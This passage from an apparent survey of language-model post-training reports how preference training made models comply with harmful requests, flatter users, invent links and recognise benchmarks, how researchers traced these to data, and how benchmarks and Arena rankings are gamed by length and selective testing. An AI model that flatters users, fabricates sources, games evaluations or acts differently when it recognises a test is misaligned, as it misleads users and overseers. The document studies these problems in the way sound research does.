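- Activation steering pushes the model's internal activity towards the trait during training, which leaves less for the model itself to learn.

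All four reduced the planted traits substantially, though removing tokens worked less well for broad traits such as cheerfulness than for goblins.

This is better evidence for the remedies than for the search, because the researchers knew which trait they had planted and used separate examples of it to locate it inside the model. A developer checking a new dataset has no such examples. The planted pairs were also about 50 times as common as the rare groups the method found in Dolci.

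### What the method found in Dolci and Tülu 3

Bhalla and colleagues tested four models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. They trained most of them on Dolci, but according to Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a plainer account of the work, they trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama on Tülu 3's preference pairs. In each case, DPO raised general benchmark scores but also made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests, an increase Goodfire calls substantial. The models also refused fewer harmless requests, which is an improvement.

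The researchers traced some of the added compliance to pairs in which the chosen answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. The labelling procedure plausibly explains these pairs. Tülu 3 reused UltraFeedback's four rating criteria, none of which includes an instruction to prefer a refusal, and a refusal looks unhelpful.

An average score can hide an increase in sycophancy. Bhalla and colleagues expected DPO to make the model more sycophantic, but its overall score on sycophancy tests barely changed. The increase appeared only on nonsensical or pseudo-profound questions about physics, where the DPO model praised the user and the SFT model had replied neutrally.

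The method also flagged links, which the model added more often to answers about sensitive topics after DPO. They made the answers look better sourced, but nearly all of them were invented. The model also became better at recognising which benchmark a question came from, which makes its benchmark scores harder to trust. The strangest finding, and one few developers would think to test for, was a set of requests for fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The chosen answers wrote the scene and the rejected ones declined.

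In its own later account of the project, Ai2 (2026) stresses that the researchers could not have traced these changes without the individual pairs, the pre-DPO model and the training recipe.

### What the repairs achieved

Reward shaping did best on harmful requests. It replaces the reward with

new reward = reward − λ × concept score

where λ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the chosen answer has a reward of 1.0 and the rejected one 0.6, with scores of 0.8 and 0.1 for unwanted compliance. With λ at 0.5, the rewards become 0.6 and 0.55. Most of the chosen answer's advantage came from compliance, so little is left for the model to learn from that pair. Reversing the sign encourages a concept, such as refusing, instead.

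Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. The models kept much of their gain on general benchmarks. Reward shaping can push a model further in the desired direction than filtering, which can only remove unwanted influences from the data. But it changes the training signal and leaves the preference pairs as they are, so this result is weak evidence of how well cleaning a dataset would work by itself.

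The narrower problems were harder to fix. On average, the best intervention reduced flattery about physics, the odd fan fiction, invented links and benchmark recognition, but only the drop in invented links was statistically significant, and they were still more common than before DPO. The researchers removed preference pairs that matched the fan fiction, yet DPO still made the model somewhat more willing to write it. They later found a larger set of similar examples in the instruction-tuning data.

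Corrections can also spread to related behaviours. When Bhalla and colleagues trained against one formatting habit, such as bold text, the model often used fewer tables and emojis too. That may be acceptable for formatting, but it would be worse if training against flattery also made the model less polite or less willing to agree with a user who is right.

Goodfire sells a platform built on these techniques, so independent replication would be valuable. But the paper reports failed repairs as well as successful ones, which makes its main results easier to believe.

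### Tracing a behaviour to particular pairs

Xiao and Aranguri worked backward from OLMo 2 after it had gone through DPO. They looked for the preference pairs that had led it to comply with the class of harmful requests that the standard tests had missed.

In one study, researchers took prompts on which the model's answers had changed during DPO and ran the old and new answers through the SFT model. They used the difference in the model's internal activity to represent the change in behaviour as a direction. They then calculated a similar direction for every preference pair, from the rejected answer to the chosen one, and ranked the pairs by how closely their directions matched the behaviour's. The closest matches were considered the most likely causes of the change. Near the top of the ranking, the researchers repeatedly found pairs in which the chosen answer complied with a harmful request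 and the rejected answer refused.

A resemblance doesn't prove a cause, so they changed the data and trained again from the SFT model. They either removed the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, about 8% of the total, or switched their labels so that the rejected answer became the chosen one:

| Change to the data | Harmful answers | GSM8K | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.63% | 72.5 | 6.8% |
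| Remove 30,000 random pairs | 6.67% | 72.0 | 8.8% |
| Remove the top 30,000 | 2.86% | 72.9 | 9.2% |
| Switch 30,000 random labels | 4.96% | 68.5 | 10.8% |
| Switch the top 30,000 labels | 1.66% | 68.2 | 11.2% |

Label switching reduced harmful answers most, but part of the reduction did not depend on the ranking. Switching labels at random also lowered the rate, from 7.63% to 4.96%, probably because thousands of wrong labels weaken DPO as a whole. Both kinds of switching lowered the maths score by about four points. Relative to their own random controls, filtering cut harmful answers by 57% and switching cut them by 67%. Filtering left the maths score intact, so it looks like the better choice unless removing the last percentage point of harmful answers matters a great deal.

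Switching labels also needs many pairs to work. The rate was still 6.38% when the researchers switched only the top 3,000 labels, compared with 5.13% when they removed those pairs.

Twenty language models had written the answers, and some of them accounted for a disproportionate share of the high-ranked pairs. Removing every pair from the four most overrepresented models cut the harmful rate to 2.33% and left the maths score at 72.1. A developer could run this check without looking inside the model, by counting how often each source model's chosen answers comply where the rejected answer refuses.

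The evidence is mixed on whether internal activity is a better guide than having a language model read the data. With 3,000 pairs removed, an LLM judge that rated the answers' toxicity did better than Xiao and Aranguri's internal-activity method (3.48% against 5.13%), but it did worse when 30,000 were removed (3.61% against 2.86%). Running the judge over the whole dataset cost about $500, compared with $30 for their method. All these results concern one behaviour in one family of models, and testing each edit required another full DPO run.

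### How Olmo's values changed between stages

*Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (Sun, Conmy and Engels) tracks the values of Olmo 3 7B Instruct through its training stages. "Values" here means the considerations the model favours when a question brings two of them into conflict. Safety-related values became more prominent during instruction tuning and less prominent during DPO.

They then tried to predict the changes during DPO from the preference pairs alone. They compared the difference between the model's internal representations of chosen and rejected answers with a direction for each value. The predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.741, where 1 would mean the method had put all the values in the right order.

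Most of the change in values came from the model refusing less often, and Sun and colleagues think their predictions probably captured mainly this drop in refusals. A high correlation across many values may therefore reflect one successful prediction more than many separate ones.

Like the two studies of harmful requests, their result suggests that preference training on Ai2's data makes models refuse less. The three studies are not fully independent, since they use related datasets and Aranguri worked on both studies of harmful requests. None of them shows that DPO reduces refusals in general, and a dataset whose chosen answers refuse harmful requests could make a model refuse more.

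Methods that compare only the chosen and rejected answers can also mispredict the effect of training, because they don't account for what the model would have written by itself. Suppose both answers in a pair comply with a harmful request, but the chosen one adds a warning. The comparison suggests that training will make the model more careful. But if the model would have refused the request, learning to write answers like the chosen one could make it less careful.

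### Describing what human labels favour

The same kind of check works on human feedback. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) separates the preferences a dataset can measure from those the labellers express. If both answers to every prompt are equally formal, the labels can't show whether people prefer formality. A developer can check for this before paying anyone to label the answers.

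Movva and colleagues represented each answer as a list of numbers that captures its meaning, took the difference between the two answers in a pair, and used a sparse autoencoder to reduce it to a few of 32 features. A language model described each feature in words. The researchers then estimated how much each one changed an answer's chance of winning, holding length constant. They covered seven datasets, including these:

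| Dataset | Feature of an answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists or bold text | +19 points |
| HH-RLHF | Complies with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| HH-RLHF | Gives advice instead of asking a question | +7 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 points |

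Combining datasets can teach a model contradictory preferences. HH-RLHF's labellers preferred answers that turned down violent or illegal requests, while Chatbot Arena's voters strongly disliked refusals. If the two are pooled, when the model refuses will depend on how many pairs come from each dataset and which prompts they cover, rather than on a considered policy.

Predictions from these features improved on guessing by about two thirds as much as an ordinary reward model's did. The features also matched labellers' written reasons in 60% of the cases checked, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. The associations may not be causal, but a model can still learn from them. The analysis excluded maths, coding and other questions with a correct answer, so it can't show whether labellers prefer correct answers to polished ones.

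When Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful examples in the Chatbot Arena data, the reward model's safety score on RewardBench 2 improved by 37% with no loss in overall performance. A separate test is needed to find out whether a language model trained with the corrected labels would also behave more safely.

### When removing examples does little

Developers may not always be able to remove an unwanted habit by finding and deleting the examples behind it. Rosser and Lee tried this on instruction data and mostly failed. They took Olmo 3 7B from before instruction tuning and trained it on about 25,000 of the model's instruction examples. They then ranked the examples by their likely contribution to each of seven behaviours, using LLM judges and several methods based on the model's internals.

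Removing the top 10% or 25% of examples rarely worked better than removing the same number at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top 10% for that habit didn't make the model use it less. Deleting every bold marker from the training data didn't reduce the share of answers with bold text either. Refusal was the main exception. Filtering reduced it, and it returned when the researchers added the relevant examples to a coding-only dataset.

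The ranking methods can work in some cases. In a control experiment, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 harmless conversations with 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, a kind of training data known to cause wider misbehaviour. Removing the 6,000 examples that an LLM judge ranked highest reduced misaligned answers from 18.7% to zero, while removing 6,000 at random reduced them only to 13.9%.

Rosser and Lee suspect that the model learned most of the seven behaviours in mid-training, as parts of a general assistant character, and that instruction tuning then brought out the whole character at once. Training on coding problems alone also produced most of the behaviours, which supports this explanation. Alternatively, thousands of examples may each contribute a little, with no small group responsible.

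The experiment used 1% of the instruction data and trained only a small set of added weights. About 49% of the resulting model's answers were usable, compared with 98% for the published Olmo model. A full training run might therefore respond differently to filtering.

The result also concerns only instruction tuning. In DPO, the model learns from differences between chosen and rejected answers, so removing a consistent difference stops DPO from teaching it. That may be why Bhalla and colleagues could reduce bold text during DPO while Rosser and Lee could not during instruction tuning. But Bhalla and colleagues aimed only to bring formatting back to the SFT model's level, so habits that the SFT model already had would have remained.

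Filtering therefore looks most promising when preference training introduced the behaviour, the relevant pairs share a clear pattern, and few other examples teach it. Refusal meets these conditions fairly well, but a model's general tone often doesn't.

### An order for the checks

These findings suggest a sequence that starts with the cheapest checks and leaves the expensive ones until there is something specific to test:

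1. Remove duplicates, benchmark questions and answers in which a model names the wrong developer.
2. Compare chosen and rejected answers for length, formatting and refusals. Do this separately for each subject and each source model, because overall averages can cancel out.
3. Look for less obvious patterns. Have a strong language model predict side effects from samples, and use feature-based methods on the full dataset if the tools are available. People should then read the pairs behind each warning. Djuhera and colleagues have published annotated copies of five open preference datasets, which can save some of this work.
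4. Write a test for each predicted change and run it on the SFT model. If the behaviour is already there, editing the preference data is unlikely to remove it.
5. Train a small trial model and compare its answers with the SFT model's, including on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Trace any unwanted change to particular pairs or source models.
6. Remove or relabel those pairs and repeat the trial, alongside a control that makes the same change to an equal number of random pairs. Go ahead with the full run only if the targeted edit clearly beats the control without harming other results. Otherwise, look for the cause in the instruction data or mid-training.

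## Testing helpfulness by comparing answers

After training a model on preference pairs, a developer wants to know whether people would find its answers more helpful than another model's. Few everyday requests have an answer key, so the usual tests compare pairs of answers, like those in the training data. Either an LLM judge compares the model's answers with those of a fixed reference model, or people vote for the better of two models' answers without knowing which model wrote each.

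### The main tests

AlpacaEval began as a quick check for people working on Alpaca. Its 805 prompts resemble what visitors typed into Alpaca's public demo. In the current version, AlpacaEval 2, the tested model and GPT-4 Turbo both answer every prompt. GPT-4 Turbo also acts as the judge, giving the probability that the tested model's answer is better. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) defines the win rate as the average of these probabilities, so 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 on three prompts would give 50%. A win rate of 30% means that the judge usually preferred GPT-4 Turbo's answers, not that 70% of the tested model's answers were bad.

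Other tests use different prompts, judges and reference models. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *HREF*, compare several of them with their own test, which is the fourth in this table:

| Test | Prompts | Judge | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80 | GPT-4 | Nothing (each answer gets a score) |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Arena-Hard | 500 | GPT-4 Turbo | An early GPT-4 |
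| HREF | 4,258 | Mainly Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 405B |
| Chatbot Arena | Whatever users type | Users | Another anonymous model |

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started Chatbot Arena in 2023. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. Arena-Hard uses the site's difficult prompts that call for knowledge or problem-solving.

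### Why developers use them

These tests can cover answers that no program can grade, such as a poem, a travel plan or advice on buying a car. Unlike OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT, Arena voters judge answers to their own requests, so they don't have to guess what the user wanted. Their votes record which answers users choose when they can't see which model wrote them.

Unlike the prompts in a fixed test, those on Arena also change as people find new uses for chatbots. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025.

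Live voting is too slow and expensive to use on every trial model, so LLM judges are useful for testing these. A developer can run AlpacaEval on each new version and compare the results on identical prompts.

Arena's voters, however, are not a representative sample of users. Singh and colleagues cite a set of 33,000 Arena conversations that includes dozens of questions about Star Trek but none that mention Chaucer. Arena also limits prompts to 12,000 characters, which rules out questions about long documents. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* calls the site crucial for a first ranking of models but notes that it isn't a controlled experiment.

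### How votes become ratings

Arena turns votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry formula, which also underlies reward models. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang describe the calculation as a logistic regression in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. Each vote is coded as +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for all others, and the regression finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely. Two models that have never been paired can still be compared through shared opponents.

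Arena reports these strengths on the scale used for chess ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap ÷ 400))

Ignoring ties, a rating gap of 100 points gives the higher-rated model a win rate of about 64%. A 200-point gap gives 76%, and a 10-point gap gives 51.4%.

The differences at the top of the ranking are much smaller than 100 points. Mehr News' *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی*, an Iranian agency's report on Arena, gives the top four text scores on 21 August 2026 as 1508, 1504, 1502 and 1498, from 7.9 million votes on 394 models. By the formula, the fourth model would win nearly 49% of its battles against the first. OpenAI's best model, which had scored 1482 and stood 18th two days earlier, would still win about 46%. A single user can therefore struggle to notice the difference between the first model and those ranked below it.

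Some of these gaps may also be due to chance. Arena now publishes a "rank spread" next to each model's rank, which gives the best and worst ranks the model could have, given the confidence intervals of all the scores.

### How well judges agree with people

One way to validate an LLM judge is to compare its individual choices with people's. *RainbowPO* (2024) reports that AlpacaEval's developers used about 20,000 human annotations for this. The other way is to check whether the judge ranks models in the same order as Arena's voters.

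For HREF, Lyu and colleagues had four people compare each of 1,752 pairs of answers. They measured how often a judge matched the most common choice among three of the four people, then averaged over the four possible groups of three. Llama 3.1 70B matched that choice 66.2% of the time, GPT-4 Turbo 64.8% and GPT-4 59.4%. The person left out of each group matched it 67.0% of the time, and random guessing matched it 48.2% of the time.

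The best judge therefore predicted a person's preferences nearly as well as another person did, but people did not predict each other's preferences very well. Agreement was lowest for open-ended tasks such as brainstorming and summarising, and higher where the answer was easy to verify.

A judge that makes many errors can still rank models well if the errors are random, because they largely cancel out over hundreds of prompts. With 805 prompts, chance alone should rarely move a win rate near 50% by more than about 3.5 points. Errors that consistently favour one kind of answer don't cancel out, so these are the ones test designers try to remove.

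### Where judges go wrong

Some judges favour an answer because of its position, so AlpacaEval shows the answers in random order.

Randomizing the order of the answers does not control for their length. Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to answer AlpacaEval's prompts with as much detail as possible, and its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50.0% to 64.3%. When they asked it to be concise while keeping all the necessary information, the rate fell to 22.9%.

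AlpacaEval's developers originally did not correct for length because people showed a similar bias toward longer answers in the data they analysed. But whether people prefer longer answers depends on who is judging and what they are reading. In the HREF comparisons, where Lyu and colleagues had balanced longer and shorter answers, always picking the shorter answer agreed with people 53.2% of the time, and always picking the longer one agreed 43.1% of the time. The longer answer did better in only a few tasks, such as brainstorming.

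LLM judges can also favor lists and other formatting, and their own style of writing. To test for this last bias, Dubois and colleagues had three models judge the same contestants against GPT-4 Turbo. Mistral Large gave its own answers a win rate of 45.5%, while GPT-4 Turbo gave them 32.7%. Part of this 13-point difference arose because Mistral gave higher win rates in general. It rated the other three contestants 4 to 10 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo did. The rest looks like a preference for its own answers. Even so, all three judges ranked the contestants in the same order, and Mistral placed two others above itself.

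Lyu and colleagues found a stronger pattern when they asked LLM judges to compare models' answers with human-written ones. Every judge strongly preferred the models'. The researchers attribute this preference to style, but they didn't show the human-written answers to the people who rated the pairs, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have chosen differently. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, crowdworkers often preferred GPT-4's answers to human ones too.

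### Correcting AlpacaEval for length

To correct for length, Dubois and colleagues estimate what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. They first fit a formula to the judge's preferences:

P(model wins) = logistic(model term + length term + prompt term)

The model term is the difference in general strength between the tested model and the reference. The prompt term allows for how difficult each prompt is and how that affects the two models. The length term is

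φ × tanh(difference in length ÷ standard deviation of the differences)

where φ measures how much length affects the comparison for that model. The tanh function flattens out, so each additional paragraph counts for less than the one before.

The corrected win rate sets the length term to zero and averages the resulting probabilities over all prompts. Suppose two models are equally strong, the prompt term is zero and φ is 1. If the tested model's answer is longer by one standard deviation, the length term is 0.76 and the formula gives it a 68% chance of winning. At two standard deviations, the chance is 72%. The corrected win rate is 50% in both cases.

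This greatly reduced the reward for adding words:

| Model | Ordinary win rate: concise / normal / detailed | Corrected win rate: concise / normal / detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 / 50.0 / 64.3 | 41.9 / 50.0 / 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 / 18.3 / 24.6 | 23.0 / 23.7 / 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 / 15.7 / 24.4 | 18.2 / 25.3 / 30.3 |

The ranking changed too. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were a little over half as long as the reference model's, rose 20 places as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. An open model from Snorkel, with answers 28% longer than the reference model's, fell eight places. The models that lost the most were mostly open models with preference training. Dubois and colleagues suggest that these models' developers had exploited the length bias, intentionally or not, while trying to raise their AlpacaEval scores.

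The correction also raised the rank correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. A statistical test of the increase gave a p-value of 0.07, so it could be due to chance. Arena is itself an imperfect standard, and Dubois and colleagues call it a "silver standard" because its voters may respond to surface features more than to accuracy.

A correction for length can itself be exploited. A developer could cut every answer to a few characters except the ones most likely to win, and the formula would then attribute the losses to length. When the researchers did this to GPT-4's answers, the ordinary win rate was 3.7% but the corrected one was 25.9%. Adding a mild penalty on large values of φ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the ordinary one.

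Changes in answer length also affect the corrected score, even when they aren't meant to game it. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained to write to a requested length. Its corrected win rate varied from 23% to 29% depending only on the length its developers asked for.

Some of that variation may be legitimate, since the correction estimates how the answers would compare if they were equally long, while users read them at their actual lengths.

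### Giving the judge a human-written answer

HREF addresses stylistic bias by showing the judge a human-written answer for most types of task. Lyu and colleagues hired people to write 4,258 prompts with answers, covering 11 types of task such as summarising, rewriting and checking facts. The judge compares the tested model's answers with those of Llama 3.1 405B. When Llama 3.1 70B was the judge, seeing the human-written answers raised its overall agreement with people from 66.2% to 67.9%. Agreement rose from 64.8% to 73.0% for questions about a supplied text but fell from 65.3% to 62.5% for brainstorming, probably because one person's ideas are a poor guide to other people's.

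The researchers therefore chose a method for each type of task. For brainstorming and summarising, the judge works without the human-written answer. For open questions and fact-checking, a small program replaces the judge and picks whichever answer is more similar to the human-written one. This combination agreed with people 69.4% of the time, more often than another person did. That figure is somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the same comparisons to choose the methods and to measure agreement.

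Separate scores for each task can reveal changes that an average would hide. The HREF results for Tülu 3 70B before and after DPO are an example:

| Task | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | 2.8 | 51.3 |
| Summarising | 4.0 | 27.7 |
| Extracting information | 28.2 | 39.1 |
| Questions about a supplied text | 37.6 | 35.9 |
| Reasoning about numbers in a table | 60.4 | 25.4 |
| Open questions | 95.1 | 56.9 |
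| All 11 types | 23.6 | 42.8 |

The overall score nearly doubled, while the scores for open questions and numerical reasoning fell sharply. These two scores may not measure how well a model answers open questions or reasons with numbers. Dolly 12B, a weak model from 2023 with an overall score of 8.6, got 75.5 on open questions, while the far stronger Mistral Large got 58.8. A similarity program probably gives higher scores to short answers that resemble the human one, even when another answer is more useful. On numerical reasoning, the old Vicuna 13B got 55.8 and Qwen 2.5 72B got 23.4, so the judge may have scored answers higher when they were as brief as the reference.

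HREF is practical for open projects because anyone can download its judge, which means it can't change without notice as a company's online model can. The judge also costs less than a twelfth as much to run as GPT-4 Turbo, and running it locally keeps the test prompts secret. Ai2 had found many AlpacaEval prompts in a public collection of chatbot conversations that developers use for training.

### Arena's style control

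People respond to style as well, so Arena's developers applied a similar correction to human votes. Li and colleagues added four features to the regression: the length of each answer and its numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. For length, the feature is

(length of A − length of B) ÷ (length of A + length of B)

Comparing a 520-token answer with a 500-token one gives 0.02, while comparing a 40-token answer with a 20-token one gives 0.33. Both pairs differ by 20 tokens, but a reader would notice only the second difference. The regression estimates how much each feature affects the votes, and the strength those features don't explain is the model's style-controlled rating.

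With style control, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. Of the four style features, length had by far the largest effect. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone.

AlpacaEval estimates the effect of length separately for each model, whereas Arena estimates one effect for all votes. On Arena, a model that uses extra length to explain its reasoning therefore loses as much credit per token as one that pads its answers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better, and that a regression on existing votes can't separate the effect of length from that of quality. They propose randomised trials to separate them.

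### The Llama 4 episode

Style became a public controversy in April 2025, when Meta released its Llama 4 models. Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick in Arena, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", that was different from the one people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised "to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the downloadable version to the site and promised to change its rules.

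The votes were real, and voters may well have preferred the customised model, but a developer who chose Llama 4 because of its rating would have downloaded a different one.

### Private tests and unequal data

Singh and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion* the same month. They analysed about two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers, and concluded that Arena's practices favoured a few large companies. Eight of the 13 researchers worked for Cohere, and the group disclosed that the company had submitted models to Arena.

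"The Leaderboard Illusion" mainly objected that a developer could test many versions of a model anonymously on Arena and publish only the best result. It reported 27 such versions from Meta in the month before Llama 4 and ten from Google between January and March 2025. Meta's total was 43 when Arena's separate ranking for images was included.

Picking the best of several scores inflates a rating even if the versions are identical. If the scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of s, the best of ten is on average about 1.5s too high, and the best of 27 about 2s. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues secretly entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the 32-billion-parameter model scored 1097 and 1059.

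Arena replied that the confidence intervals for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but the inflation comes from choosing the best of several noisy scores. The more important disagreement is over the size of the inflation. Singh and colleagues report simulated gains of about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena objected that these figures depend entirely on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, which shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive.

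Arena's estimate seems reasonable for chance alone. The copies of Aya had intervals of roughly ±20 points, which implies an s of about 10 and a gain of about 20 points for the best of 27. With more votes, s shrinks, so a gain of 50 or 100 points after thousands of votes would require real differences in how voters rate the versions. Arena thinks it is good if testing helps a company find its best model. Singh and colleagues reply that the company finds the version best suited to Arena, which gives it an advantage over competitors if they can submit only one.

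The second complaint was about data. A company that runs its own model for Arena sees every prompt sent to that model, so it collects more prompts when the model takes part in more battles. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. On some days a single OpenAI or Google model took part in 34% of battles, compared with at most 3.3% for a model from the start-up Reka. Arena says it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience.

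Arena also disputed a claim that open models received only 8.8% of the data, and put their share at 40.9%. The figures differ mostly because of whether open-weight models are counted. In the paper, fully open-source models have 8.9% of the data, and adding open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%.

Old prompts are useful to a developer partly because people repeat them. Of the December 2024 prompts that Cohere received, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To find out how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model that differed only in the share of Arena data:

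| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard against Llama 3.1 8B | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9 | 65.9 |

The win rate on Arena-Hard more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell slightly. Arena pointed out that Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge and 500 fixed prompts, so the result doesn't show that a model's rating on the live site would improve as much. The MMLU score is also weak evidence that the model had merely adapted to Arena, because better training on conversations needn't improve a model's factual knowledge. A chat test with prompts from different users would have been a fairer check.

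A third problem is that rankings can change when Arena stops showing a model to voters. Singh and colleagues counted 205 such models, although Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. In a simulation, they had four models compete first mostly on one type of task and then mostly on another. Model B, for example, had a 90% chance of beating model D on the first type but only a 20% chance on the second. When they retired D halfway through, all four models ranked differently than when D stayed. LMArena says it weights votes so that uneven sampling doesn't bias the ratings, but weighting can't make up for the votes a model would have received after it was retired.

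### What Arena has changed

By September 2025, Arena's published policy allowed any developer to test several versions before release, if Arena had the capacity. Arena marked the scores of models tested this way as preliminary until they had received enough new votes after release. The new votes reduce the inflation that comes from picking a version that scored well by luck. Arena also listed retired models publicly.

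The April 2026 rules address what happened with Llama 4. A developer that wants a score listed before a model's public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can be retested. Arena also removes a model that hasn't been publicly released within two weeks of its score.

Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every private result permanently and suggested a limit of three versions per developer at a time. Arena included neither measure in its September 2025 policy, under which it sent the results of anonymous tests only to the developer.

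Arena has become a large business. In January 2026 it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, and LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it works with. UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation* reports another funding round in October and annualised revenue of $100 million in June. Arena earns money by selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other businesses, so it depends financially on companies whose models it ranks. This makes public data and a published method more important, since outsiders need them to check the rankings, though it doesn't show that Arena favours those companies.

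Arena's newer measures rely less on asking people which answer they prefer. In 2026 it added a factuality measure that checks individual claims, and in October an index of how often AI agents take unauthorised actions, misattribute information or falsely report finishing a task. Since July, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*, it has offered AutoEvals, which rank models using reward models trained on millions of its users' votes. AutoEvals are faster than waiting for new votes, but a developer with enough Arena data could train a similar reward model and optimise against it, with the risks of over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured.

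## Testing instruction following with checkable constraints

Tests such as AlpacaEval and Arena record whether a judge or a user prefers an answer as a whole. Users also set requirements, such as a 100-word limit, that a program can check without a judge. Developers use "instruction following" in two senses. In the broad sense, it means serving the intent behind a request, which OpenAI's contractors judged for InstructGPT and which HREF measures. In the precise sense, it means meeting literal constraints, which IFEval measures.

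A model can write a good response that breaks a checkable constraint, or a poor one that meets it. If a user asks for a 100-word summary, the model may write a good summary that runs to 120 words, or exactly 100 words of nonsense.

### How IFEval works

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a Google benchmark designed to avoid relying on human raters or LLM judges. (This is not the Zhou who led LIMA.) Each of its 541 prompts has a task and one or more constraints. There are 25 types of constraint, covering keywords, length, letter case, punctuation, the language of the answer, and formats such as JSON. A short program for each type checks whether an answer complies. Typical constraints are to write at least 400 words, use no commas, or give two different answers separated by six asterisks.

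The researchers wrote the prompts by attaching one to three randomly chosen constraints to simple tasks. They used a language model to remove illogical combinations and reword the rest, so that a tested model couldn't score well just by knowing one phrasing. They then checked and edited every prompt by hand.

Strict scoring checks the answer exactly as the model wrote it, so it can fail an answer for a trivial reason. For example, if the prompt asks for an email that ends with a particular postscript and the model puts the postscript in bold, the extra asterisks break the match. Loose scoring therefore also tries the answer without asterisks, without its first line and without its last line, in every combination. The constraint counts as met if any of the eight versions, including the original, passes.

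### One answer, four scores

Suppose a prompt asks for an email that invites Sam to lunch, has at most 30 words, contains no commas, and ends with the exact phrase "See you there." The model puts "Hi Sam," on the first line. Below it, the model writes "The noodle bar on Mill Street has reopened. Shall we try it on Friday at noon? See you there."

| Constraint | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| At most 30 words | Met (21 words) | Met |
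| No commas | Not met | Met |
| Ends with "See you there." | Met | Met |
| Score per instruction | 2 of 3 (67%) | 3 of 3 (100%) |
| Score per prompt | 0 | 1 |

The score per instruction is the share of constraints that the answer meets, while the score per prompt requires all of them. Under strict scoring, the email meets only two constraints, so it fails the prompt. Loose scoring removes the first line, which contains the only comma, so the email wrongly passes. Zhou and colleagues expected such errors and recommend loose scores only as a complement to strict ones.

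The choice of score can affect a result more than the choice of model. In 2023, GPT-4's answers scored 76.9% per prompt and 83.6% per instruction under strict scoring, and 79.3% and 85.4% under loose scoring. It isn't always clear which score a published result uses. Lambert and colleagues say they report loose scores per prompt for Tülu 3, but one of their results tables labels the same figures as strict.

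None of the four scores depends on whether the email makes sense. An email about Sam's dentist would score the same if it had the same length, comma and ending.

### Turning the checks into rewards

The programs that score IFEval can also supply the reward in RLVR. Under Olmo 3's all-or-nothing rule, the lunch invitation would score 0. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) instead adds up separate rewards for each constraint. With equal weights, the invitation would score 2 out of 3. Partial credit lets the model learn even when none of its answers meets every constraint.

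Training prompts are easy to make. Pyatkin and colleagues, most of them at Ai2, took requests from Tülu 3's instruction data and added randomly chosen constraints, using a list of known conflicts to avoid contradictions. Most of their experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 such prompts, and a typical run took about a day on eight GPUs.

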